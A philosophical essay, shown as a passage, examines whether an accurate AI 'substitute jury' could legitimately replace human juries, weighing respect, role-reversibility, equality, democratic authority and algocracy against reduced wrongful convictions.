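If engineers made the substitute jury report everything that settled a hard question of law, it would sometimes have to publish the equivalent of Ruling B*. The reasons that actually settle a question can conflict with the reasons the law accepts, for machines as well as judges. This conflict doesn't arise over who broke into the house, because if the evidence is evenly balanced, the machine must acquit and can openly report that as its reason.

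### What better explanations cannot provide

The woman has now testified, answered questions and received the true reasons for her conviction, and her lawyer has tested those reasons. All of this came from improving the system. She may still complain that nothing understood her and that nobody is accountable to her for the verdict.

"Understood" can mean that the machine followed what she said, asked sensible questions and drew the right conclusions. A better system can do that. But she may mean that she wanted the decision-maker to grasp what the accusation and a prison sentence mean to her. That requires a mind that can do so, which a human has and a machine may not. If the conversation and the verdict are exactly the same without such a mind, she has lost nothing that she could detect. But people can be wronged without knowing it, as the jurors are when the secret clerk deceives them.

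Human jurors don't always provide this deeper understanding either. Some listen to a defendant without sympathy, and courts don't set their verdicts aside for that. Tasioulas would say that human judging still leaves room for hope, because people could live up to the ideal even when they don't. That is a reason to value human courts, but it is hard to base a particular defendant's claim on it. A machine that gave her the true reasons has done more for her than a judge who might have given them.

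The complaint that nobody answers to her is harder to meet. A human judge can commit himself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to this decision as what the law requires. Tasioulas thinks these commitments let the judge take responsibility for the decision, and that a machine can't make them. He accepts that the people who design and introduce a system are answerable for it. But they answer to everyone it affects as a group, and none of them decided this woman's case. He also cites the philosopher R. A. Duff and others, who hold that a criminal trial calls people to account as well as finding out what they did. If the court demands that she answer for her conduct, she can reasonably expect someone to answer for the court's conduct too.

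Only a human being, or at least something that can make commitments, can satisfy this claim, so more listening and better explanations from the machine won't be enough. A jury satisfies it only in part, since the jurors decide a person's case themselves but never have to justify the verdict to her.

Tasioulas leaves open how much weight it should have. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors, though she prefers the algorithm. In the invented case, an innocent woman who insisted on a human jury would raise her chance of conviction from 5% to 20%. She might reasonably choose that for herself, but it would be much harder to justify a court making that choice for her.

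## The claim to be judged by a fellow human being

Some people would still object to a machine that listened to the defendant, gave her its true reasons and convicted her correctly. They think she has a claim to be judged by another human being, so no improvement to the machine could satisfy them, though they disagree about what the human adds.

### Bearing the weight of a verdict

We can respect someone as a cellist because she plays well, but we can also respect her simply as a person, whatever her merits. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall called this second attitude recognition respect. It means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. Courts owe it equally to the defendants they convict and those they acquit.

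The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that people can't give this respect by machine. She is thinking of decisions such as a life sentence, or a refusal to pay for treatment that would save a patient's life. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some roles, such as judge and doctor, carry duties to particular people, including a duty of recognition respect.
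2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision for this individual, understand what it will mean for their life, and take responsibility for it.
3. An AI system can't do this.
4. If a machine decides and people merely pass on the result, nobody does it.
5. So the decision denies the individual recognition respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

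Many philosophers have asked who should answer for a machine's mistakes. Susienka's complaint would remain if the machine made none.

Susienka thinks AI systems can't bear moral weight because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and don't share human vulnerability. She cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. For example, advice to forgive your brother carries more force from someone who has had to forgive her own. Susienka adds that even a machine with the right capacities would lack the relationships that give people obligations to one another. This is harder to defend in the case of juries, because jurors are normally strangers to the defendant and acquire their duty to her by taking an oath. It isn't obvious why a machine that had everything else it needed couldn't acquire the duty in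 the same way.

Susienka also complains that machines judge people as members of statistical groups, perhaps by their zip code or their parents' conduct, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That last claim is too strong. Fingerprints on fresh paint count against a particular woman only because of what is generally true of fingerprints and paint, and jurors rely on such generalizations too. Susienka's complaint applies to a system that infers guilt from an address, but much less to one that relies on evidence about what the defendant did.

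### Jurors' doubt

Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, makes a similar case for them in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026). She begins with *Mercy*, a film in which an AI judge gives a man 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92% or be executed. Part of the horror is that, if the scores are accurate, about eight in every 100 people executed with a score of 92% are innocent. But Chakravarti's main objection is that a score measures only how much doubt there is, whereas jurors must also consider what kind of doubt they have.

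Suppose a juror thinks it 90% likely that a woman committed a burglary. In one version, a neighbour saw the woman from a distance and no better evidence exists. In another, phone records would show where she was that night, but nobody has obtained them. The juror is equally uncertain in both versions, but in the second the juror has reason to ask why the records are missing. This is a real difference, but a machine could detect it by calculating how much the records might change its estimate.

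A machine may still be unable to *feel* doubt. Jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and fear hurting an innocent person, and Chakravarti thinks this unease is essential to judging. If it makes jurors more careful, their error rate already reflects that, and the juries in the invented case still convict four times as many innocent people as the machine does. So the unease would need some value apart from its effect on verdicts. Perhaps it is how jurors acknowledge what they are doing to another person.

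The history of the jury complicates this defence. Chakravarti draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of taking on a judgment that belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people share the responsibility. Some firing squads load one rifle with a blank for a similar reason. If Whitman is right, the jury is designed partly to lighten the weight each juror bears. Yet Susienka says that recognition respect fails when the weight is so diffuse that nobody acknowledges carrying it. A jury of twelve probably doesn't reach that point, but the law has not simply tried to make jurors feel the full weight of their verdicts.

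### The indifferent juror and the anguished bigot

A juror might follow the evidence closely, correctly vote to convict, and feel nothing about it. Susienka could say that this juror has failed the defendant, since she holds that we ought to feel something when we make a life-changing decision about another person. But then the defendant's claim is to a judge who feels the seriousness of the decision, and a human judge may not. A right to a human decision would give the defendant only a chance of receiving the respect Susienka wants.

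A defendant tried by a jury has a good chance of being judged by at least one person who cares. Even if half of all potential jurors were indifferent, every member of a randomly chosen jury would be indifferent only about once in 4,000 trials. But the defendant cannot check whether anyone cared. In UNC School of Law's account of the North Carolina robbery case, the defence lawyer recalls that the judge in the real trial "convicted quickly". The judge may not have cared, or may have cared a great deal and thought the case was clear.

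Someone could avoid this difficulty by saying that respect lies in conduct, so that the indifferent juror respects the defendant by listening, setting aside her dislikes and refusing to convict on a hunch. But a machine can do the equivalent of each of these. To exclude the machine while accepting the juror, one would have to say that the juror understands what prison is and decides with that understanding, even if it doesn't move her. This is probably the most defensible version of Susienka's second premise. It makes the objection depend on whether the machine understands what it is doing, rather than on its lack of emotion.

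Suppose a juror lies awake during the trial, thinking about what prison will do to the young black defendant and his mother. He votes to convict because he believes black men are dangerous, and he weeps at the verdict. He has endorsed the decision for this defendant, understands its consequences, and accepts responsibility for it. He bears its moral weight, but he hasn't respected the defendant. On Darwall's definition, this is because he gave great weight to the defendant's suffering but too little to his being a person, whom a court may punish only for what he has done.

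Bearing the weight is therefore not enough for recognition respect, which also requires deciding on the right grounds. The machine may decide on better grounds than some people do, even if it bears no weight. A defendant could reasonably choose an unbiased machine over the anguished bigot. Susienka accepts something close to this, allowing that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them from having one.

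A defender of juries will point out that the bigot is only one of twelve. The Conversation's *Jurors aren't impartial* (2025) argues that deliberation exposes jurors' biases to challenge, so a diverse jury helps guard against prejudices that a lone judge might never have to defend. Anwar and colleagues' finding about all-white jury pools gives this some support, though diversity protects only defendants who get a diverse jury. Jurors can also vote on a prejudice they never mention in the jury room.

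### Whether someone else could bear the weight

Perhaps the people who replace the jury with a machine could feel responsible for its verdicts. Legislators who vote for a war know that it will kill people they can't name, and the good ones are troubled by it. The legislators who authorized the machine could be troubled in the same way by the ten innocent people it convicts in every 1,000 trials. They might even take wrongful convictions more seriously than jurors do, since a juror sees one case and never learns how often juries are wrong.

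Susienka would say that this is the wrong kind of responsibility, because bearing the weight of a decision means endorsing a decision about a particular person, and the legislators endorsed only a policy. Their worry may lead them to improve the system, but it isn't a response to the woman accused of burglary.

The judge who passes sentence is a better candidate. The substitute jury delivers only the verdict, so a human judge could still hear from the woman about her life, decide what should happen to her and tell her in person. In an ordinary jury trial, the judge also sentences people on a verdict she didn't reach and may privately doubt. If she can show recognition respect by sentencing people well when a jury reached the verdict, she can do so when a machine reached it. Much of what Susienka wants to protect would then survive. But nobody would bear the weight of finding the woman guilty.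 An innocent woman would probably care most about that finding, which is also where she would most want accuracy.

The court could also appoint someone to study the case and deliver the algorithm's verdict face to face, with no power to change it. A doctor who tells a patient the result of a scan does something humane and valuable, even if a machine found the tumour. But a guilty verdict condemns someone as well as informing them, and the messenger can't really endorse a condemnation they have no power to refuse. Susienka says that merely reporting a machine's decision is not enough. If the court let the messenger reject the verdict, it would be appointing a second judge.

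### A judge who could stand in the dock

A defendant might care less about what the judge feels than about whether the judge could ever be in her position. Role-reversibility is the condition that those who judge could themselves come to be judged in the same way. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend it in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, which Frank Pasquale reviewed for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, in 2019. They hold that role-reversibility has value even if it makes no decision more accurate. In steps:

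1. In a democracy, citizens are collectively responsible for judging one another.
2. They share this responsibility only if the people who judge and the people they judge could change places.
3. A machine can't change places with a defendant, because it can't experience punishment as a human being would.
4. So a defendant before a machine is in the position of someone hearing from an oracle, and citizens are no longer judging one another.

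Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that the judge should be able to say that we have imposed these limits on ourselves, and that someone else happens to be the one who must answer to them this time. They argue that the defendant should be able to say that we carry out this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be doing so this time.

Their main example is the jury. They say jurors respond to the act of judging as human beings rather than as officials, so a jury trial acknowledges the human toll of judgment even when an official would have reached the same verdict. Their argument doesn't rely on jurors having a better sense of right and wrong than officials, and whether jurors also represent the public is a separate question.

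The substitute jury meets part of this standard. The legislators who authorized it, the engineers who built it and the voters who elected the legislators could all be tried by it, so they can truthfully say that they imposed these limits on themselves. But the woman accused of burglary can't say that we carry out the process ourselves, so the argument needs a reason why carrying it out ourselves matters too. It doesn't always seem to matter, since few drivers object to a speed camera on the ground that nobody can fine the camera for speeding. But speeding is a minor offence and measuring it takes no judgment, while a burglary conviction condemns someone and may require the court to decide what she intended.

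It is also unclear in what sense the judge must be able to change places with the defendant. A wealthy judge who convicts a homeless man of sleeping in a doorway is very unlikely to face the same charge. In English law only a mother can commit infanticide, yet men serve on juries in infanticide trials. The judge who convicted the 17-year-old in North Carolina was too old to face juvenile court for any new offence. If judges and jurors had to run a real risk of facing the same charge, all these people would be disqualified along with the machine.

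A more plausible condition is that the judge must be subject to the criminal law in general. A king exempt from prosecution would fail this test, and many people would object to him as a judge even if he were wise and fair. This is good evidence that role-reversibility matters to people. But they may object because he is a person who ranks above everyone else, in which case the problem is inequality.

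A legislature could try to make a machine meet the condition by statute. The statute might let a court put the substitute jury on trial if there is evidence that it favours the prosecution, and order engineers to retrain or delete it. Pasquale would not accept this as true punishment. He argues that a robot might look remorseful on its way to jail but would only be simulating the emotion, because it feels no regret and no dismay at losing its freedom.

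Feelings can't be the whole explanation, though. A man whose brain injury has left him unable to feel fear or regret can still serve on a jury. He is the defendant's fellow citizen because prison would take years of his life, including time with his children. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument therefore seems to require a judge whose life punishment could damage. Present machines probably have no such life. If a future machine did, the argument would not exclude it, and anyone who still wanted a human judge would need a different reason.

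Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also expect people who could change places with a defendant to take the decision more seriously. This may be true, but people probably find it easier to imagine changing places with someone like themselves. Jurors would then take decisions about defendants who resemble them more seriously than decisions about other defendants.

### Equality under a machine

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that many familiar political ideas depend on a claim that no one should stand above or below anyone else. Sharp (2023) writes in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that people hold this claim only against other people. They have a complaint when others have more power or authority, or receive more regard, and nothing tempers the difference. This explains why even a just state needs justifying, since it has enormous power over us and consists of other people.

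If only a person can be someone's superior, a machine can't be. On Kolodny's account, a black defendant has an obvious complaint against a prejudiced all-white jury, because the jurors have great power over him, give him no reasons and regard him as less than themselves. It is hard to see what complaint he would have against the substitute jury, since it is a machine, not a person, and belongs to no higher rank. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) similarly argue in *Rule by Automation* that, in government generally, replacing officials' discretion with automated systems reduces human domination and hierarchy, so people who value free and equal relationships have strong reasons to support it. Their view is close to D'Amato's ideal of rule by law rather than by persons.

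The argument doesn't depend on Kolodny's version of equality. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares it with the republican ideal of non-domination, or freedom from other agents' uncontrolled power. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that people who are nobody's subordinates also escape "rule by a will other than one's own". If the substitute jury has no will, being judged by it is not in itself rule by another will.

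But the jury already does much to limit jurors' power over defendants. Sharp thinks Kolodny is too dismissive of rotation and selection by lot as ways of reducing hierarchy among citizens, and the jury uses both. A juror doesn't seek the job and has power over one defendant for only a few days or weeks. Rotation does little about contempt, however. If each new jury is prejudiced against the same group, different people will still treat that group's members as inferior.

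The machine's advantage disappears if someone rules through it. Under a principle Kolodny calls supersession, if one person controls how another uses power over you, you are subordinate to the one in control. If the go-between is a machine, you are subordinate to whoever controls it. If an engineer secretly adjusted the substitute jury to convict 10% of innocent defendants instead of 5%, there would be 1,000 more wrongful convictions in 100,000 trials like those in the invented case. A corrupt juror can affect only one trial at a time and usually has to win over eleven other people. The engineer can also excuse himself by saying that the machine decided.

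Kolodny's account favours the substitute jury over a biased human jury only if nobody has special control of the machine. At the least, a legislature that citizens elect on equal terms would have to set the machine's standards, and no engineer, minister or company could have the power to change them unnoticed.

Someone could also argue that equality takes more than having no superiors, and Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge that relational theories can be understood this way. Prisoners kept in separate cells and fed by machines may have no one ranked above them, but they are hardly a society of equals, because they have no dealings with one another. Similarly, Susienka argues that if AI judged everyone in court, it would treat them all alike, but no judge would recognize the defendant as a human being of equal worth. On this view, a trial gives citizens an opportunity to treat one another as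 equals. A prejudiced jury fails to use that opportunity, but replacing the jury with a machine takes it away.

Sharp objects that Kolodny doesn't identify any deeper interest that explains why inferiority is bad, and this objection helps to decide between these views. If the deeper interest is in avoiding another person's contempt, the machine is clearly better than the biased jury. If it is in having some influence over the powers that control one's life, a machine that nobody can influence might be as bad as a despot, even though it isn't a person and despises no one.

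### What people lose when they stop judging

Judging may also be good for the people who do it. Susienka argues that citizens who hand over serious decisions lose some of their ability to make them and some of their sense of responsibility for their society. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values that people live by together. She also cites the law professor Norman Spaulding, who holds that any statement of what the law requires in a free society also raises the question of whether people should follow it.

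A juror who has to convict a father of stealing medicine may go home convinced that the law is wrong, tell her friends and vote accordingly. If a machine convicts such fathers instead, no juror has that experience, and a cruel law may last longer. This objection is partly about outcomes, since later defendants suffer if the law stays in force.

A court could preserve some of this experience without letting jurors decide the verdict. It could ask groups of citizens to sit through the trials the machine decides, discuss them and tell the legislature whether the law seems just. Susienka would probably find this inadequate, because people whose opinions change nothing don't have what Dewey called "effective responsibility". The citizens would have more of it if the legislature had to respond publicly to what they said.

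In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity that everyone has as a human being, which no technology can reduce, from the social dignity that comes with a role. Judges have social dignity because they weigh arguments, give reasons and answer for their conclusions, and they stand to lose it if AI tools supply the conclusions. They may end up overseeing a machine's output, and their own reasoning may weaken from lack of use. A judge who disagrees with the machine looks passive if she defers to it and may look defensive or irrational if she overrules it. Tamez and Symons doubt that software could replace a respected colleague who presses a judge to think again.

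They also consider the objection that fairer results would be worth some loss of status. They reply that current tools don't yet offer enough benefit to justify that loss, and that sentencing involves more than predicting risk. This is a sensible reply about current tools, but it doesn't answer the objection in the case of the substitute jury, whose benefits are stipulated.

Tamez and Symons themselves say that a decline in the dignity of some roles might be good. People once calculated navigational tables by hand, and their skill deserved respect. But a government that kept them at work after machines had become more reliable would have put these workers' standing ahead of sailors' lives. A court likewise exists mainly for the people it judges and protects, so its officials' dignity is a weak reason to accept worse verdicts.

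The loss of skill is a better reason for caution. If people stop holding human trials for fifty years and then discover a serious fault in the machine, they may no longer know how to replace it. They could hold some human trials to preserve the skill, but at the invented error rates, human juries would convict about three more innocent people per 100 trials than the machine would. Mock trials would be safer, but jurors who know that nobody will go to prison don't get the experience that Susienka and Chakravarti value.

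### The thirty innocent people

If courts keep human juries out of respect for defendants, someone should be able to explain that to the 30 additional innocent people whom juries would convict in every 1,000 trials. An honest explanation would be something like "We had a court that would have acquitted you, but we used a jury because its twelve members would bear the weight of condemning you."

Most of them would find this outrageous, and they could appeal to respect too. Giving proper weight to someone's being a person surely includes trying hard not to imprison them for something they didn't do. If a legislature knowingly leaves innocent defendants at greater risk of conviction than it has to, the system as a whole seems to treat them with less respect, even if being judged by a human is more respectful in itself.

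A defender of juries could answer that all 1,000 defendants benefit from human judgment, while only 30 are wrongly convicted because of it. Suppose each wrongful conviction means five years in prison. To outweigh the total of 150 years, human judgment would have to be worth about eight weeks in prison to each of the other 970 defendants. Some people might well accept eight more weeks in prison to be judged by a human, so the comparison is closer than it first appears. But this calculation treats a year of undeserved imprisonment as no worse than a year of deserved imprisonment. It also lets small benefits to many people outweigh severe harm to a few, which individual rights exist to prevent. If we compare people's complaints one at a time, as Scanlon would, an innocent prisoner has a much stronger complaint than a guilty one who received the right verdict from a machine.

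Perhaps each defendant should choose between a human jury and an algorithm. American courts already let people refuse a lawyer and defend themselves, although most would do better with one. If the sentence is five years, an innocent defendant who chose a human jury would accept nine more months in prison on average, but nobody would impose that risk on her.

Unfortunately, guilty defendants would have a selfish reason to choose a jury, because human juries acquit more of the guilty than the machine does. Once jurors realized this, they might treat the choice as a sign of guilt, even when an innocent woman made it because she wanted fellow human beings to judge her.

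Respect is a much stronger reason to choose human judgment when that choice harms no innocent people. If the only choice were between the machine and the equally accurate panel of human experts, Susienka's argument would be a good reason to prefer the panel, even at some extra expense. She also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, provided we are clear about what we are giving up. Her argument shows that we lose something by using AI, but not that avoiding this loss is worth 30 wrongful convictions.

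The legislature could also keep the jury and give the machine a more limited job. Every defendant would have a human jury. If the jury convicted, the machine would examine the same evidence and could overturn the conviction, but it could never convict anyone itself. If the machine errs only where juries also err, the results are these:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Innocent but convicted | Guilty but acquitted |
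|---|---|---|
| Human jury alone | 40 | 80 |
| Substitute jury alone | 10 | 40 |
| Human jury, with the machine able to overturn convictions | 10 | 80 |

Nobody would go to prison unless twelve people had decided that they should, and the 30 innocent people would go free. Keeping the human jury would mean acquitting 40 more guilty people than the substitute jury would, and paying to run both. Courts already accept that some guilty people will go free when they exclude forced confessions. However careless the jurors became, this court would convict at most the ten innocent people whom the machine would have convicted anyway. But jurors who knew this might worry less about condemning an innocent person, and would then bear less of the moral weight that was the reason for keeping them.

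## Who is entitled to decide

Jurors may be entitled to give a verdict when a machine is not, even if they no longer worry about their mistakes. That entitlement may not depend on how they feel about the verdict or how often someone else would get it right.

That is a claim about legitimacy, a decision-maker's entitlement to make and enforce a decision, which is separate from whether the decision is just. A jury that convicts an innocent man after a careful trial has reached an unjust verdict, yet most people think the prison may hold him until a court discovers the mistake. If a jury wrongly acquits a burglar and his victim locks him in a cellar for two years, the burglar may get the punishment he deserves, but the victim has no right to impose it. In the extreme case of the secret clerk, 950 out of 1,000 verdicts are correct, but she isn't entitled to issue any of them.

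### Knowing better and being in charge

According to the better-decision argument, the power to decide should go to whoever would use it best. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) calls this kind of reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the person who knows best what ought to be done, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient about his illness, but her right to operate on him comes mainly from his consent.

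Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You invest well and care about her, and you would manage her money better than she does, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it.

These examples show that competence isn't always enough to entitle someone to decide. They are less helpful about courts, because each begins with someone who already has the right to decide, as the patient does about his body and the friend does about her money. Nobody starts out with a right to decide whether a stranger committed burglary, but somebody has to do it, so it is reasonable to look for the most competent candidate. A critic of the substitute jury therefore has to explain why someone else already has the right to decide.

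Estlund's explanation is that nobody may use force on others without a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many false views qualify, but some views don't, such as those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their own race should rule the others. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund thinks that doesn't entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because a sane and decent person can reject that doctrine.

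Estlund is writing about governments rather than computers, but one can use his requirement to argue against the substitute jury:

1. The state may not force people to accept a procedure on grounds that a qualified point of view could reject.
2. The reason for replacing juries is that the machine makes fewer mistakes.
3. Some people with qualified points of view doubt that it does.
4. So the state may not impose the machine for that reason, even if the machine really does make fewer mistakes.

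The third premise is plausible for any real system, because courts have no list of who is guilty to check it against. People who distrust the test cases, or the company that ran them, needn't be crazy or vicious. The premise is less plausible if engineers have tested the machine on thousands of staged crimes, whose organizers knew who did what, and published all the results. Someone who still denied its accuracy might be like someone who denies that aspirin relieves headaches. Whether the premise holds in this case depends on whether ignoring good evidence disqualifies a point of view, and Estlund doesn't give a complete list of what does.

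Raz's account of authority has no such requirement. On his view, it matters whether people would in fact act better by following the machine, and reasonable doubts about its accuracy are a separate issue.

### Why a fallible jury can bind people

The jury, which makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, also has to meet Estlund's requirement. To explain how it can, he imagines a community called Prejuria, whose members agree that theft and assault are wrong but have no courts. A dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper named Prudence Powers sneak out of a rival's store just before it burned down. Nobody will trade with her or speak to her anymore, people accost her in public, and she is afraid to leave her house.

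The Prejurians could carry on like this. They could also let the church fathers, who want to confine Powers to her home for 19 years, meet on Friday nights and announce on Saturday mornings whom to punish. Or they could adopt a private group's plan for trials in which six randomly selected citizens hear the case for and against each accused person and decide.

No legislature has authorized these juries, and nobody has agreed to obey them. Estlund argues that they would have authority anyway, meaning the moral power to require or forbid actions. If a jury acquits Powers, her neighbours must stop punishing her even if she did start the fire. Otherwise, anyone who disagreed with a verdict could act on their own opinion, as people did before there were juries. But in his discussion of Prejuria, he leaves open whether a jailer must keep holding someone the jury convicted by mistake.

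A group of volunteers might acquire power over people who never agreed to it through what Estlund calls normative consent. He argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, refusing doesn't free you from it. Suppose the only person in a lifeboat who knows how to ration water asks the others to follow her instructions. A passenger who refuses out of spite isn't then free to drink as much as he likes. Some people will object that a duty to agree is different from an agreement. If I ought to have promised to help you move house and didn't, I have behaved badly, but I haven't broken a promise. This objection is more convincing for house-moving than for lifeboats, which suggests that its strength depends largely on how urgent the need is.

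Prejuria urgently needs courts. Life without them is a disaster, and everyone has a duty to do their share to end it. Refusing the juries would be wrong because nobody with a qualified point of view could deny that they do better than the present disorder. People may refuse the church fathers, though, because they are all men of one religion and a reasonable person may doubt that they would judge any more accurately than the neighbours do. For Estlund, that doubt is enough to justify refusal even if the church fathers are in fact excellent judges.

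Accuracy is therefore part of what gives a jury its authority. Fairness alone would not be enough. A coin toss is fair in the sense that it gives everyone the same influence over the result, namely none, but a court that convicted people at random would give the neighbours little reason to respect its verdicts. Estlund (2009) adds in a later overview of the argument, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, that juries would lose the accuracy their authority depends on if jurors made little effort to reach good verdicts. Once a procedure is accurate enough, and everyone reasonable can see that it is, its decisions can bind people even when they are wrong. Estlund's view lies between instrumentalism and the view that only fairness matters.

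Suppose some engineers in Prejuria offer the community the substitute jury, a machine that meets the same urgent need and does far better than chance. It belongs to no church, but its designers might, and people could reasonably ask whether the designers' outlook affects its verdicts. If public testing settles that doubt, refusing the machine looks as wrong as refusing the juries. Estlund also says that democracy is the most accurate of the procedures that everyone reasonable can accept. If courts should meet the same standard, his theory supports keeping the jury only while reasonable people can doubt that the machine is more accurate, and replacing the jury once they cannot.

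### Whether the jury is a democratic body

Estlund uses the jury to explain why democratic laws have authority. In his comparison, juries and democratic governments both deal with an urgent common problem, neither places one group above the rest, and all reasonable people can see that both do better than chance. Many people defend the jury as democracy at work, but Estlund doesn't derive its authority from its being democratic. A machine could share at least some of the features he lists.

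In the unpublished draft *Democracy, judgment, and juries*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg doubts that the jury is a democratic institution in itself. Its central task is to find out whether someone is guilty, while few people think a legislature should ignore everyone's interests and simply look for the truth. Juries may help democracy by bringing different people together and teaching them to discuss public matters, but these are conditions or side effects of the jury's work, and other institutions could provide them. Until the 1960s, American juries consisted mostly of prominent citizens, so their membership wasn't always very democratic either.

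She also describes how the juror's role has changed. Medieval English jurors came from the neighbourhood of the crime, and the courts expected them to use what they knew about it. Modern courts usually treat such knowledge as a source of bias. A New York court moved the trial of the police officers who killed Amadou Diallo from the Bronx to Albany, about 150 miles away, although Bronx jurors might have known better than Albany jurors how dangerous his street was. If jurors were entitled to decide because they knew the place and the people, a machine that knew neither could hardly replace them. But a modern juror is supposed to know nothing about the case beyond what she hears in court, and the same is true of the substitute jury.

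One can accept much of this and still think the jury is democratic. A parliament's central task is to make laws, but a king can do that too, so a parliament is democratic because of who makes the laws and how they got the job. Similarly, a jury could be democratic because its members are ordinary citizens chosen by lot, even though the question they decide has a correct answer. Schwartzberg's doubts are more damaging to the claim that jury service is valuable because of what it teaches jurors, since a defendant facing prison could reasonably object that the purpose of her trial isn't to educate them.

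### Replacing jurors with experts

Comparing someone's reactions to the machine and to the equally accurate expert panel can help to identify the complaint.

| Accepts the panel? | Accepts the machine? | What the complaint is probably about |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No human being decides |
| No | No | Ordinary citizens no longer decide |
| No | Yes | Some citizens have power that others lack |

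Someone who rejects both the panel and the machine may also object that the machine isn't human. We can find out by asking them whether replacing the panel with the machine would make things worse. If they say no, their only complaint is that the jurors were displaced.

The Netherlands tries people for serious crimes before professional judges, without jurors or lay judges. If only ordinary citizens may convict people, as the complaint about displaced jurors implies, then every Dutch prisoner is held illegitimately, and few people believe that. A defender of juries could claim more modestly that a country which has long used juries shouldn't take this power from its citizens without their agreement. This is reasonable, but under it citizens could agree to give up the power, and it applies to the panel as much as to the machine.

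Estlund's argument can support accepting the machine but rejecting the panel, though this view may look strange. Accepting the panel means accepting that certain fellow citizens are better judges than oneself. If its members mostly come from the same few universities and neighbourhoods, a reasonable person might suspect that they share an unnoticed bias. In the invented case this suspicion is false, because the panel's mistakes fall evenly on different groups, but like the suspicion about the church fathers, it may still count. Accepting the machine doesn't require anyone to accept another citizen as a better judge, unless the people who control it turn out to be in charge.

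### What power is for, how it works and who holds it

Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions often treat a system as legitimate because it is accurate, fair, efficient or under the control of experts. Others treat it as legitimate because the public accepts it. But the public can be wrong, as when people thought well of the energy company Enron before they learned about its misconduct. Public acceptance is perceived legitimacy, which is worth measuring but doesn't establish that anyone is entitled to the power they hold.

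Stone and Mittelstadt take a better set of questions from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who asks what people use power for, how they use it, and who holds it. Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) is mainly about systems that stand between people, such as search engines and social media. He thinks the power these systems give their operators can be acceptable if the operators use it for justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and have the authority to use it.

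The substitute jury does well on the first two standards. It exists to punish the guilty and spare the innocent, and it could follow good procedures by hearing defendants and giving them its true reasons. It is harder to say who holds the power, though it is probably not the machine. Stone and Mittelstadt regard legitimacy as a relation between the people who wield power through a system and the people subject to it. Those who wield power include the official who applies the system and everyone who makes important choices about its design and use. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that gives American judges a risk score for defendants. They argue that using it before trial gave its maker, Northpointe, some of the state's influence over who stays in jail.

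One important choice in the substitute jury case is how probable guilt must be for the machine to convict. A lower threshold will usually catch more guilty people and convict more innocent ones. Whoever sets it decides how many innocent people to imprison in order to catch the guilty, and engineering skill doesn't qualify anyone to decide that. Jurors now decide for themselves what counts as reasonable doubt, with some guidance from the judge. Using the machine would move this decision from thousands of jurors to a few people who might never enter a courtroom.

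Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that reasons acceptable to everyone could settle such choices, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh the two mistakes. They are more hopeful about democratic authorization, in which everyone has equal influence over who gets the power and under what limits. Consent from the people a system judges would also give it legitimacy, but defendants don't choose to be in court.

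They also point out that it can be right to let someone use power they aren't entitled to. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but it was still right to enforce the law against murder. So even proving that the substitute jury is illegitimate wouldn't show that nobody should use it. Sparing 30 innocent people in every 1,000 trials might be reason enough to use it anyway, though its illegitimacy would still need to be corrected.

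### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so shape how people deal with one another. In a 2016 paper, he asked whether this threatens the legitimacy of government. Chomanski (2022), a philosopher who thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, reconstructs the worry in this way:

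1. Algocracy relies on algorithms that people can't see into.
2. People can't understand decisions made in this way or take an informed part in them.
3. A government's decisions aren't legitimate unless people can do both.
4. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski weakens the third premise. In his version, a lack of understanding and informed participation is a reason to think a decision *less* legitimate, but other things may outweigh it. He adds that Danaher doesn't seem to accept the stronger version either. Danaher thinks algorithms could greatly help collect taxes, for example, by finding patterns that overworked officials miss.

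Chomanski takes the worry seriously before he answers it. Suppose a city must consult its residents before changing the law, and it holds the meeting somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is free to attend, but the city can't honestly claim to have consulted them. He thinks a government is in a similar position if it publishes an algorithm that people could understand only after years of expensive study. Poor people would be the least able to afford the study, and the algorithm often makes decisions about them.

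Chomanski replies with a series of cases about Queen Oona, who judges criminal trials. An ideal queen would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her true reasons. Oona wants to please the nobles, and she is harsher when she is hungry. She then gets advice from a court sage who never explains herself, and the queen's verdicts become more accurate. Later, independent auditors find that the sage does even better alone, so the queen starts deferring to her whenever the two disagree. He thinks each change is an improvement, although the reasons behind the verdicts become harder to know.

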